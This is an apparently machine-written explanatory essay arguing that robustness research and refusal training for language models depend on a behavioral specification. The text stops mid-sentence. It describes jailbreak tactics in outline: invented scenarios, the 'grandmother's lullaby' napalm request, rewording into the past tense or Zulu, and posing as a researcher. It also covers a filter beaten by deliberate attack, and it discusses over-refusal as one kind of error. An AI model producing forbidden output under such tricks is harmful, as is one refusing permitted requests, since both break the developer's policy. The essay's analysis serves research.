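# Why adversarial robustness and refusal training presuppose a behavioral specification

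## The claim that robustness research does not depend on the target

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning system's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Much of the earlier research dealt with programs that label images. A large part now deals with language models, the systems behind chatbots, and with whether a user can talk a model into answering requests that its developer trained it to decline.

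Some researchers consider robustness research useful whatever AI systems should ultimately serve. They reason that people may never agree on that, but hardly anyone wants a system that a stranger can talk out of its rules. However, calling a model's response a failure requires a standard for what it should have done. For a chatbot, that standard is a set of rules about which answers are allowed and forbidden, which somebody had to write or at least assume.

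### Targets, specifications and refusals

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of writing, and it learns grammar, facts and many ways of talking, some of them unpleasant. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In the usual method, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes it, they encode the preferences people show into a reward function, which scores each output, and then adjust the model so that its outputs score high. The paper criticizes researchers for rarely defining the values they are training for, and says many use ready-made ones that come with popular datasets and benchmarks.

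The *alignment target* is what an AI system should serve or aim at. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as candidates, and argues that the differences between them are significant. These differences appear even in small tasks. If a traveler tells an assistant to book the cheapest flight, and that flight involves two nights on an airport bench, following the instruction would conflict with the traveler's interests.

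A *behavioral specification* ("specification" for short) is more concrete than a target. It is a rule, written or implicit, that divides the possible outputs for each input and context into allowed and forbidden ones. Target and specification do not determine each other. Two developers who both want to serve users' interests may set different limits on medical advice, and they may agree on those limits even if they disagree about the target.

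A homework helper for schoolchildren might have a specification that forbids giving the finished answer to an assigned exercise and allows everything else a tutor would do. *Refusal training* means training a model to decline the requests its specification forbids and answer the rest. The developers would show this model many requests for the finished answer, each with a polite refusal, and many requests for an explanation, each with an explanation.

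A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce output its specification forbids. If a school forbids its homework helper to give finished answers, a pupil might ask for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud, and the model might write it with the answers included. Invented scenarios of this kind are a common tactic, according to *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023). *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes an early trick against ChatGPT in which the user posed as a researcher on the harms of language models and asked for test cases of things a model should not say. If the school allowed finished answers, the pupil's exchange would be ordinary good service, even though its text would be identical.

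Jailbreaks are one kind of *adversarial example*. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn et al., 2025) describes adversarial examples as altered inputs that an attacker has optimized to mislead a model into predictions that are wrong or out of line with its intended behavior. In the classic case, an attacker adds a faint, carefully computed pattern of noise to a photograph of a tortoise, and the classifier labels it a tank even though a person still sees a tortoise. This case also depends on a standard, that pictures of tortoises should be labeled "tortoise", which goes unmentioned because nobody disputes it.

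### The claim at its strongest

The strongest version of the claim is that the hard part of alignment is getting an AI system to hold to any target at all, under attack and in situations its training never covered, and that this part is the same for every target. On this view, choosing the target is a separate job for other people, so a method for making a system hold to a target is useful to everyone, including people who would choose a different one.

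In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, the forum writer Roko (2023) distinguishes "aimability", building AI systems that do what their developer, owner or user intends, good or bad, from "goalcraft", working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. Roko argues that people can work on either without knowing much about the other, because the mechanisms of aiming depend little on the goal. The post compares the two to designing a car engine and deciding where to drive. Roko also thinks that nearly all technical alignment work is on aimability, where a researcher can quickly show progress on a metric and publish, and wants more attention for goalcraft.

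The comparison with the engine is fair up to a point. An engine designer can ignore the destination but has to know whether the vehicle will carry two people or twenty tons of gravel.

The best-known version of the idea comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. In a 2023 forum post, Soares restates his long-held view that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing powerful cognition "at anything at all", and much less of it in deciding what to point it at. He wrote the post to correct some readers' mistaken impression that he thought a practical AI would have a tidy internal slot for its goal, and that the challenge was to put the right goal into it. He expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of improvised parts with no separate goal. What such a mind ends up doing will, in his view, depend on how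 it resolves its internal conflicts as it reflects on itself. He thinks that giving it anything like a goal slot that stays stable through that process would take a mastery of cognition that people are very unlikely to reach merely by trying to build a mind that works.

Soares says at the start that he is clearing up a misunderstanding, not arguing for the view, so the post is good evidence of what he believes but offers very little support for it. The post is also about stable goals and does not discuss refusals or jailbreaks.

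Soares's example is the diamond maximizer, which Yudkowsky (2015) set out in detail in *Diamond maximizer*. The task is to describe a program that would create as much diamond as it could if run on an impossibly large but finite computer. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it has a crisp physical definition: carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This avoids disputes about human values, and the vast computing power removes the engineering limits. The problem is still hard because the program has to keep track of what counts as carbon even if the universe turns out to obey different laws from the ones its designers assumed, and it has to keep its goal while building other agents or improving itself. Soares complains that people answer the puzzle with training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some settings, which misses the point.

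The example supports the claim in one respect, because it shows that a great deal of difficulty remains after the moral difficulty is removed. But the problem still has a target, defined down to the number of bonds per atom. An AI that filled the universe with graphite would not have solved the problem, however steadily it did so.

### From stable goals to jailbreaks

Carrying this over to robustness research takes a further step, because holding a goal and withstanding attack can come apart. A crude keyword filter refuses reliably and has no goals. In the other direction, FAR.AI (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, considers a system whose aims are fine but which attackers can still exploit, and concludes that such a system would not necessarily be dangerous. (FAR.AI is a nonprofit that does AI safety research.)

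A forum post from early 2026, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, openly treats jailbreaks as a test of whether developers can give a model the goal they intend. It starts from the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody can reliably aim a superintelligent AI at any goal. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. Someone then rewords a request so that it no longer resembles the training material, for instance by putting it in the past tense or translating it into Zulu, and the model complies. The post takes this to mean that the model has learned something that produces refusals on familiar requests but is not the rule its trainers had in mind. If developers with strong commercial reasons to succeed cannot instill "don't help people cause obvious serious harm", it argues,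 there is little reason to hope that richer values will take hold by themselves.

Early in the post, the author restricts the argument to unambiguous cases, such as recipes for nerve agents, where no human rater would have marked compliance as a good answer. This is a sensible way to keep the argument clean, but it means the argument relies on a specification that everyone happens to agree on. The comments below the post show how quickly that agreement ends. One commenter brings up an old trick in which the user asks for the recipe for napalm as the lullaby a late grandmother used to sing. The commenter argues that if the story were true, the user would already know the recipe and repeating it would do no further harm, so the model reasoned acceptably but believed a lie. Whether the model's answer was a violation depends on the specification. It violates one that forbids the recipe in every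 context, but if the specification forbids only foreseeable harm, somebody has to decide how much the model should have suspected.

FAR.AI argues that robustness would help people who favor quite different plans for aligning a powerful AI system. Most such plans use helper systems to train or check the main system, for example a model that scores its answers, and they fail if the main system learns to exploit the helper. FAR.AI judged that all five families of plans it reviewed carry at least some risk of this, with the highest risk where the helper supplies the training signal. Even so, FAR.AI had to define success. It deliberately set a low bar, counting robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit systems to cause catastrophic outcomes, even if attackers can permanently trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade. This definition is also a specification, though a minimal one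 that most people would accept.

The closest thing in practice to target-agnostic robustness research is a project that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, began in August 2021. In *Redwood Research’s current project*, Shlegeris (2021) explains that there may someday be a very powerful system that must never show some behavior, such as deceiving its creators, and a slow but trustworthy way to check its outputs for that behavior. Redwood wanted to practice using such a check to build a system that never shows the behavior. It used a model that continued snippets of fan fiction, and forbade continuations in which anyone was injured. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) calls "no injuries" "an arbitrary choice".

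Shlegeris and the Redwood team say that the choice of rule matters little for learning how to enforce one. This is the closest any of these authors comes to saying that robustness research can do without a specification.

### Why people who disagree find it attractive

The claim is appealing because someone who wants AI to follow instructions and someone who wants it to act on good values both lose if a stranger can override whatever the developer put in. Gabriel expects moral disagreement to last, and he thinks the central challenge for theorists is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify the true ones. Engineers who cannot wait for those principles have reason to look for work that will be useful however the disagreement ends, and robustness seems like a hedge for this reason. The matter is more urgent for those who fear that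 a misaligned AI could end humanity. Carlini and colleagues point out that, if this fear is right, a single attack that made an AI with that power misaligned would be devastating.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) reports that Gabriel himself questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that people can work on the technical challenge separately from the normative one. The paper's reason is that targets differ in how much the relevant data costs and how reliable it is, which affects which technical approach is feasible. A user's instructions are in the prompt, but researchers have to collect evidence about what a society values and then argue over it. A training method that works well for instructions may be useless for societal values.

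### Three readings of "target-agnostic"

Research is *target-agnostic* if it is useful whichever alignment target is right. People who use the term, or the idea behind it, can mean quite different things. Researchers can design a robustness method without knowing the target, but they can't test whether it prevents the wrong behavior until someone specifies which behavior is wrong.

In its strongest form, the claim is that the research needs no specification, because one can state the method or the result without saying which outputs are allowed. This is true of some findings about models. A researcher can measure how often a model changes its answer when a question is rephrased in the past tense without specifying which answers are allowed, but calling the change a failure requires such a specification.

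A more modest reading of the claim is that the research works for any specification, though someone must supply one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a software example, FORGE, which checks the actions of AI agents against a policy. The paper states explicitly that the operator must fix the policy before the agent runs and that the guarantee holds relative to that policy. Even so, FORGE cannot enforce every policy, because it checks only actions that pass through points its designers chose. A policy about another channel, such as data that the agent's code writes directly to a network socket, would go unenforced until someone added a check there.

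The same reading applies to Redwood's general recipe. Ziegler and colleagues leave the rule open, representing it as a function *c*(*x*, *y*) that returns "true" whenever output *y* in response to input *x* would be a catastrophe. The injury rule was one choice of *c*. A preference alone is not enough to supply *c*, because somebody must be able to evaluate it safely on any new example during training. This excludes rules whose violations nobody can recognize, which may include some of the rules people care about most.

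The claim could also mean that the results *carry over*, so that what researchers built or measured under one specification still holds under another without their redoing the work. This reading would matter most to people who expect the rules to change, but neither Soares's post nor the diamond maximizer supports it. A method that works equally well for diamonds and graphite does not turn a finished diamond maximizer into a graphite maximizer.

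Redwood's project illustrates how much of a finished system can depend on the particular rule. The team trained a classifier to judge whether a continuation injured someone, using well over 100,000 snippets that contractors had labeled by hand. The contractors needed a definition of injury that worked for fan fiction. Shlegeris reports that damage to skeletons and robots did not count, and that the contractors then asked about vampires, who are undead but resemble people, and the Terminator, who is a cyborg. If Redwood had later decided that robots count, it could have kept the same training procedure, but some unknown share of the labels would have been wrong, and so would the error rates computed from them.

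On ordinary stories, filtering with the first version of the classifier cut the share of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to about 0.003%. But after the paper came out, a team member deliberately attacking the filter with Redwood's own rewriting tools got a character's instant death past it in about 40 minutes. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler concedes that the project fell well short of its aim, and one of the remedies he proposes is a different rule. Redwood could have counted only injuries that the continuation describes vividly, and trained the story generator itself instead of a separate filter, so that a model would have to understand injuries to produce a forbidden sentence. Under the rule the team had picked, a classifier could fail just because it lost track of the plot, and a bigger model would have improved the error rates without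 Redwood learning much about alignment.

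## What has to be fixed before "robust" means anything

Redwood could measure how often its filter failed because the team had decided beforehand what counted as an injury. Many definitions of robustness seem to omit this step. They define robustness as stability, meaning that a system keeps doing the same thing, or doing it equally well, when its inputs or surroundings change. One can measure stability without deciding what the system should do, so a chatbot that answers every question with the same insult would count as stable.

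### Robustness as a relation

People call a coffee machine robust if it works reliably, but they rarely say under which conditions. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that this everyday usage leaves too much open for machine learning. In their analysis, a robustness claim has to specify several things. The *robustness target* is what should stay stable, the *modifier* is what changes, the *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. A full claim about the coffee machine might be that the strength of the coffee (target) varies by at most 5% (tolerance) when the hardness of the water (modifier) ranges from soft to very hard (domain). This claim doesn't cover other changes, such as a drop in voltage, which might make the same machine fail.

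In symbols, a target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* if, for every value *m* in the domain,

*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ *α*.

Here *α* is the tolerance and *d* measures how far apart two states of the target are. Whoever uses the formula has to choose *d* as well. The "do" comes from research on causation and means that somebody sets *M* to the value *m* rather than just observing that value.

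Freiesleben and Grote use "robustness target" to mean any quantity that someone wants to hold steady, which is different from the alignment target. Holding it steady can even be a bad sign. They mention saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image drove a model's decision. Researchers found that these maps stay much the same whatever the specifics of the model. The maps fully meet the definition of robustness, but an explanation of a model is of little use if it hardly depends on the model.

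The domain and the tolerance depend on how the model is used. No model performs well under every possible change, so the domain has to exclude some changes. A tool that helps doctors make decisions needs a tighter tolerance than a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The choice of robustness target determines whether a specification is necessary. Take the homework helper, whose school forbids finished answers. If the target is the model's response, a researcher can check whether it changed without a specification, but measuring how well the model follows the school's rules requires knowing those rules. Freiesleben and Grote discuss both kinds of target and treat performance after deployment as the most important one in current research. To measure performance, developers have to choose a loss function, which scores each output against the right one. Freiesleben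 and Grote also hold that it makes little sense to analyze a model's robustness until it does reasonably well under ordinary conditions, because before then it has more serious problems.

Even among performance measures, the choice can decide which behavior counts as robust. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, compare two ways for a self-driving car to deal with bad conditions. One car drives in the same manner whatever the light, temperature or state of the road, which may make it robust if the measure is delivery time. Another slows down when snow covers the road, which may make it robust if the measure is safety. An engineer who only knew that the second car had changed its behavior could not tell whether this was a failure. (Jensen and colleagues set deliberate attacks aside, but the same problem comes up there.)

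### Three definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers were using several incompatible definitions of an adversarial example. They sorted these with a simple notation. Let *h* be the model and *c* the function that gives the correct answer to each input. (Redwood's *c* marked forbidden outputs, whereas this one gives the right output.) For a chatbot deciding whether to refuse, the specification plays the part of *c*. An attacker takes an original input *x* and turns it into a nearby altered input *x*′. All the definitions then compare the model's response to the altered input, *h*(*x*′), with something else:

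- *Prediction change*: the attack succeeds if *h*(*x*′) differs from *h*(*x*), the model's own response to the original.
- *Corrupted instance*: the attack succeeds if *h*(*x*′) differs from *c*(*x*), the correct answer to the original.
- *Error region*: the attack succeeds if *h*(*x*′) differs from *c*(*x*′), the correct answer to the altered input.

Only prediction change leaves out the correct answer. It agrees with the other two under two assumptions. The first, initial correctness, is that the model was right about the original, so *h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*). The second, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity", is that the correct answer stays the same nearby, so *c*(*x*′) = *c*(*x*). If both hold, *h*(*x*), *c*(*x*) and *c*(*x*′) are all the same answer, so comparing *h*(*x*′) with any of them gives the same result.

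In the textbook cases both assumptions hold. The classifier labeled the tortoise correctly before the attack, and the picture still shows a tortoise afterwards. The assumptions also hold in an ordinary jailbreak, where the model refuses a forbidden request, the user rewords it but asks for the same thing, and the model complies. Both attacks succeed under all three definitions, which may be why people seldom ask which one they are using.

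The definitions give different results when an edit changes what the model should do. Suppose a pupil writes to the homework helper, "Don't explain exercise 7, just give me the answer." Under the school's specification, the model should refuse. If the pupil rearranges the words to say "Explain exercise 7, don't just give me the answer," the model should answer, because this is what the school wants pupils to ask. A model that refuses both times responds consistently, but its second refusal violates the specification.

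| Definition | Comparison | In this case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | *h*(*x*′) with *h*(*x*) | refuse, refuse | robust |
| Corrupted instance | *h*(*x*′) with *c*(*x*) | refuse, refuse | robust |
| Error region | *h*(*x*′) with *c*(*x*′) | refuse, answer | wrong |

The model's mistake is an over-refusal, but the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count it as robustness. A better model would refuse the original request and explain the exercise when asked to. Both definitions would count that change in response as a successful attack, even though the model made no mistake.

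Diochnos and colleagues make the same point about classifiers in general. If *h* is identical to *c*, its robustness under the error-region definition is infinite because it gets no input wrong. Under the other two definitions it can still be fragile, so they recommend error region as the default. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) similarly builds the correct labels into its definition. Under this definition, a change that alters the true label can't be adversarial, and if the model was wrong about the original input, a change of zero counts as an adversarial perturbation.

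The gap between the definitions can be very large. Diochnos and colleagues calculate it for rules that say yes only if certain positions in a random string of zeros and ones are all ones. To illustrate, suppose each position records whether a user has some permission. The model should answer if the user has five particular permissions, but it has learned to require those five and 95 others. By the paper's formula, an attacker has to flip about 50 positions on average to change the model's response, so the model looks very robust under the prediction-change definition. But a random user lacks only two or three of the five permissions that matter, and after the two or three flips that grant them, the model should answer but still refuses. Diochnos and colleagues also find that FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, often ends up with far more conditions than it needs, because it starts with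 the strictest rule available and drops a condition only when a training example contradicts it.

The same paper has a result that supports target-agnostic research. For any classification problem on random strings of *n* zeros and ones, and any classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√*n* positions can raise the error rate to 50%. With 10,000 positions, that is about 117 flips. The proof works for every possible *c*, and so for any specification. It requires that some answers be correct, but nobody has to say which. However, the theorem only shows how badly a classifier can do under attack, and according to the paper it does not cover the kinds of data that make up images or voices.

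Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out that the error-region definition is hard to use, even if it is the better one, because researchers usually have no labels for the altered inputs. A test set has correct answers only for the original inputs, and an attack can generate millions of variants that nobody has looked at. Wang and colleagues therefore settle for the corrupted-instance definition. They reject prediction change as an overall measure because a network that always makes the same wrong prediction would satisfy it. All three definitions are still in use. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives a separate measure of robustness for each, and all three also require choosing what counts as a small change.

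*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six language models of the time on altered programming problems without labels for the altered versions. The researchers reworded 50 problems from LeetCode, a coding practice website, and ran the models' programs against the tests for the original problems. In one series they swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", so that the old solution was no longer correct. Only 54% of the programs changed enough to fail the old tests. The others still solved the original problem. Even 54% may overstate how often the models solved the new problem, because a broken program would also fail the old tests, and the researchers had no tests for the new problems.

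In another series, Ismailov and Asanova gradually deleted the problem text. With 90% of the prompt gone, about 85% of the programs still passed, mostly because the prompt still contained a descriptive function name that revealed the task. In the abstract, they call this "over-robustness", since a model given so little information ought to fail or ask. Later in the paper, they call the same models "correctly tolerant of massive noise". Both judgments are reasonable. A user whose prompt was garbled in transit would welcome a passing program, but a user who had deleted the requirements on purpose would not. The pass rate can't settle which judgment is right, because the two users have different specifications.

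### Small changes to pixels

Small changes to pixels are the hardest case for the view that robustness requires a specification, because here robustness seems possible without one. A grayscale image is a list of brightness values, for example from 0 for black to 1 for white. Researchers measure how far apart two images are with a *norm*, a formula that turns all the differences between them into one number. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest difference at any single pixel. If the bound, written *ε*, is 0.1, an attacker may change every pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels differ. A researcher can then require the model to give the same label to every image within the bound, and sometimes prove that it does, without describing what a tortoise or any other labeled object looks like.

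However, the requirement makes sense only if all images within the bound deserve the same label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and distinguished two kinds of error. In a *sensitivity* error, the model's label changes although the correct label has not, as when the tortoise is labeled a tank. In an *invariance* error, the correct label changes but the model's does not. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and overly robust models still label it a 3. The over-refusal in the table is also an invariance error.

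They worked with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. For each image, their program searched the training data for a different digit that resembled it, allowing for small rotations, shifts and similar changes that don't affect which digit people see. It then moved the original toward that digit as far as the bound allowed. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the bound. Then 40 people labeled the altered images, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones. The team counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one. With an ℓ∞ bound of 0.4, the label changed for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones.

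Another group had trained a digit classifier and proved that, for at least 87% of the test images, it gives the correct label of the original to every image within this bound. Tramèr and colleagues ran the classifier on their altered digits. On the automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but it agreed with the human labelers on only about 60% of them (the paper gives 60% in its introduction and 63% in the detailed results). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with them on 12%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

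The proof is correct. It guarantees that the classifier will keep outputting 3, so it also guarantees an error wherever people have started to see a 5.

Training for robustness made the problem worse. On the automatically generated examples that had changed how people labeled them at this bound, an undefended model matched the new human label 51% of the time, and every defended model did worse. One defended model had 60% accuracy on the original labels under attacks of this size, but matched the new human label on only 8% of these examples.

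Tramèr and colleagues use an invented task to explain why such models do well on ordinary test images. Each input contains a number *x*₁, either +½ or −½, whose sign is the correct label. It also contains a number *x*₂, either +1 or −1, which has little to do with the label in general but nearly always has the same sign as the label in the collected data. A classifier that uses only *x*₂ gives the same answer under any change smaller than 1, so it is almost perfectly accurate even with a bound of 0.99 when scored against the original labels. But a change slightly larger than ½ can flip the sign of *x*₁, and with it the correct label, so an attacker can make the classifier wrong every time. Something similar seems to happen with real digits. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it survives changes of 0.4, but it isn't what makes the digit an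 8.

Rotating and shifting the digits during training partly fixed this by teaching the model to ignore position and tilt. Models trained this way agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended model. This training also depends on more of the specification, because somebody has to know that a tilted 3 is still a 3.

A bound of 0.4 is very large, since it lets an attacker turn black into a middling gray anywhere in the picture. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only set of images on which anyone had trained models to withstand sizable changes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) later worked under more ordinary conditions. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, with its usual bound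 of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Their best model, a record at the time, got 73.71% of 10,000 test images right under a standard battery of attacks. They examined the 2,629 altered images it got wrong and judged that 727 no longer fit their original label, because they showed either nothing recognizable or clearly something else.

Leaving out the 727 images raised the same model's score to 79.49%. The researchers also estimated that people would get only about 90% of the full altered set right. These figures are rough because the labelers were three members of the research team and GPT-4. The attack also targeted an unusually robust model, and earlier work suggests that attacks on such models fool people more often. Still, this was the field's standard test, and it sometimes marked the model wrong for not labeling an image "horse" when the image no longer looked like one.

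### Looking for a better distance

Tramèr and colleagues prove that the problem would remain even with a measure of distance that follows what people see instead of raw brightness. They call a distance *aligned* with the correct labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. They show in Lemma 4 that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that is always right.

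The proof goes in both directions. Someone with an aligned distance can keep one labeled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. This is always correct because the example with the right label is closer than all the others. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't, and this distance is aligned.

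Because of the lemma, we can't replace a specification of which requests a chatbot should refuse with a rule that it treat similar requests alike. If "similar" is to match the right treatment in every case, one request that deserves a refusal and one that deserves an answer are enough to classify every other request, by checking which of the two it is closer to. The measure of similarity would then already contain the entire specification and be just as much work to write. Consistency training has the same difficulty, because somebody has to choose alterations that leave the right response unchanged.

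The lemma sets a very high standard, since it requires every 3, however small or crooked, to be closer to every other 3 than to any 5. Robustness tests require only that the correct label stay the same within some radius, which is usually true if the radius is small enough. But choosing that radius requires knowing how far away the nearest image with a different label is, and this distance varies from image to image. Tramèr and colleagues show that with a misaligned norm, no radius is satisfactory for some inputs. Larger changes that don't affect the correct label may still fool a model trained to be stable within a smaller radius, while a model that is stable within a larger radius is bound to make invariance errors.

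Hornischer (2025) reaches a related result in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* without mentioning correct labels. Suppose a behavior counts as robust only if, whenever the model shows it on one input, the model also shows it on every input within a fixed distance. If any input can be reached from any other in steps shorter than that distance, then a robust behavior must occur on every input or on none. A model that shows the behavior on one input must also show it on the next, and so on along the chain.

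The argument requires only a chain of similar inputs, so it also applies to text. Changing one word at a time turns "How do I bake a cake?" into "How do I bake a bomb?" and then "How do I build a bomb?" If a refusal had to hold under every one-word change, a model that refused the last request would also have to refuse the first, and only a model that refused everything or nothing could meet this requirement.

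Hornischer discusses several ways around this result. It is harmless where a clear gap separates the inputs that call for different behavior, but many tasks have no such gap. The radius could instead shrink near the boundary between two behaviors. But if any radius is allowed, however small, a typical neural network that recognizes stop signs is robust no matter how it was trained, so Hornischer considers this condition too weak. A more promising option is to require the behavior on most nearby inputs instead of all of them. This relaxes the demand for stability but does not determine which changes in behavior are right.

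### In defense of norm bounds

Researchers still had good reasons to use norm bounds. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, look back on them fairly favorably, and their coauthors include Tramèr and Carlini, who both worked on the digit study. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers needed a way to specify when an altered picture still showed the cat. A norm was an imperfect but precise stand-in for visual similarity. Attackers could search for the worst change by computer, defenders could sometimes prove that no harmful change existed within the bound, and different teams could compare their results. In this account, stability within the bound was necessary for robustness but never sufficient.

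Small perturbations are also worth studying for reasons that have little to do with security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that tiny changes can reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing, while people are far less affected. This suggests that people and machines make decisions in very different ways, and it makes robustness a measure of progress separate from accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of invalid images in the norm-based benchmark but still report their results on it, and they ask for future attacks to produce only images that still fit their labels.

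This defense seems right for small bounds. But stability is necessary only if no correct label changes within the bound. With the digits and a bound of 0.4, a classifier that agreed with people about every image would fail the test. A small bound works well because people agree about cats, and changing the brightness by a few percent rarely turns a cat into something else. As with the tortoise, the labels and the choice of *ε* still form a specification, though nobody disputes it.

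With language models, the labels and the bound are both harder to settle. Rando and colleagues see no meaningful bound for jailbreaks, since a user may type anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Attack success rates therefore depend on what a judge considers harmful. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage word for word and it does, the output is harmful, but researchers learn little about the model's weaknesses.

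## Where allowed and forbidden outputs enter refusal training and jailbreak tests

An image classifier's specification is in its labels, which anyone can check against the pictures, but a chatbot's is spread across many separate decisions. Developers decide which requests go into the training data and which answers to reward, and testers decide which attacks to run and what counts as a success. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) describes most of these decisions for Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

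### How Beam acquired its policy

Reflection has a written safety policy, and it tests how well a model follows that policy across 15 categories of harm. Some of these, such as biological weapons, would be on almost anyone's list. Others depend more on what a company wants its product to be. One forbids continuing a copyrighted text from an excerpt. Another forbids pornography and graphic sexual descriptions "inappropriate for a general-purpose assistant", even if they involve only adults.

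The specification affected Beam before refusal training. When Reflection collected pretraining text, it filtered out "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information. A developer whose policy allowed erotic fiction would have had a reason to keep some of the "not safe for work" content.

The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The examples included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreak attempts, and harmless requests that look harmful. In each round of data collection, the team trained a model, looked for prompts that made it answer requests the policy forbids or refuse requests the policy allows, and added those prompts to the data for the next round.

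Reflection produced the example answers in four steps:

1. A model received the safety policy in its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and wrote several candidate answers to each request, along with its reasoning.
2. A language model acting as a judge discarded the candidates that complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one.
3. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it read like general reflection on safety principles instead of a recitation of the policy.
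4. The team deleted the policy from the system prompt and trained on what was left.

The company trained a separate safety model in this way. It then trained Beam to imitate both that model and a second one that had learned coding, reasoning and similar skills.

As a result, Beam carries the policy in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas some guardrail models (separate classifiers that check inputs or outputs) take a policy as input each time they run. Someone who downloads Beam will find no policy text to read or edit. Its reasoning may also look more independent of the policy than it is, because the third step removed the signs that the reasoning came from the policy. When Beam declines a request, it may well give an argument about harm in general, but the policy determined which requests it learned to decline this way.

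Reflection next used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a harmless request, the model passed by answering. For a harmful one, it passed by refusing or by "pivoting", which means helping with something else, such as finding safety resources. The judge only had to identify which of these the model had done. Whether the response was right depended on the label someone had already given the request, so swapping the labels in one category would have trained the model to answer the requests it now refuses in that category.

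For jailbreaks, the judge also received the undisguised request, because an encoded prompt may be hard to recognize as harmful. Someone therefore had to know what each attack was meant to elicit before the model's response could be scored.

The training data contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A specification doesn't define how much worse it is to make one kind of mistake, such as complying with a harmful request, than the other, refusing a harmless one. Developers partly settle this with choices such as the ratio. During reinforcement learning, the safety model's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Merging it with the other model then reversed about half of the rise in refusals and most of the fall in compliance.

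### The rules behind a preferred answer

Many developers train on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The person or model that marks them usually doesn't record the intermediate decisions. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, made these decisions visible by computing the labels from eight written rules. A language model first records facts about the prompt and each answer, such as the topic, whether the user wants fiction, whether the user asks for a method, and whether the answer is a refusal. The rules turn these facts into verdicts such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance", and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which answer is better.

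Suppose a user asks for an explicit short story about two adults. The rules treat sexual content as sensitive, but the request is for fiction and doesn't ask for instructions. Under these rules, the story would count as helpful compliance and a refusal would be unjustified, so training would favor the story. Under Reflection's policy, training would favor the refusal, even though the request and both answers are the same.

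Lyu and Rahmani say that their verdict names describe the policy in the rules and are not independent human assessments of the answers. Ordinary preference labels also reflect a policy, because a person who marks one answer as safer is applying one, even if nobody has written it down.

The same experiment shows how easily one study can end up using two specifications. Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on 465 preference pairs and tested it with prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal whose creators had sorted the prompts themselves. On average, the model refused about 85% of 655 toxic prompts, but also about 41% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Some refusals of harmless prompts may result from disagreement between the eight rules and OR-Bench's sorting. In the rest, the model would have failed to follow either.

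Other methods put the specification in a list of attacks. *HarmBench* (2024), which is mainly a benchmark, also introduces a form of adversarial training. An automated attacker keeps revising a pool of prompts, each meant to make the model produce a particular answer *t*. If *f*(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to *t* after the prompt *x*, training reduces two quantities:

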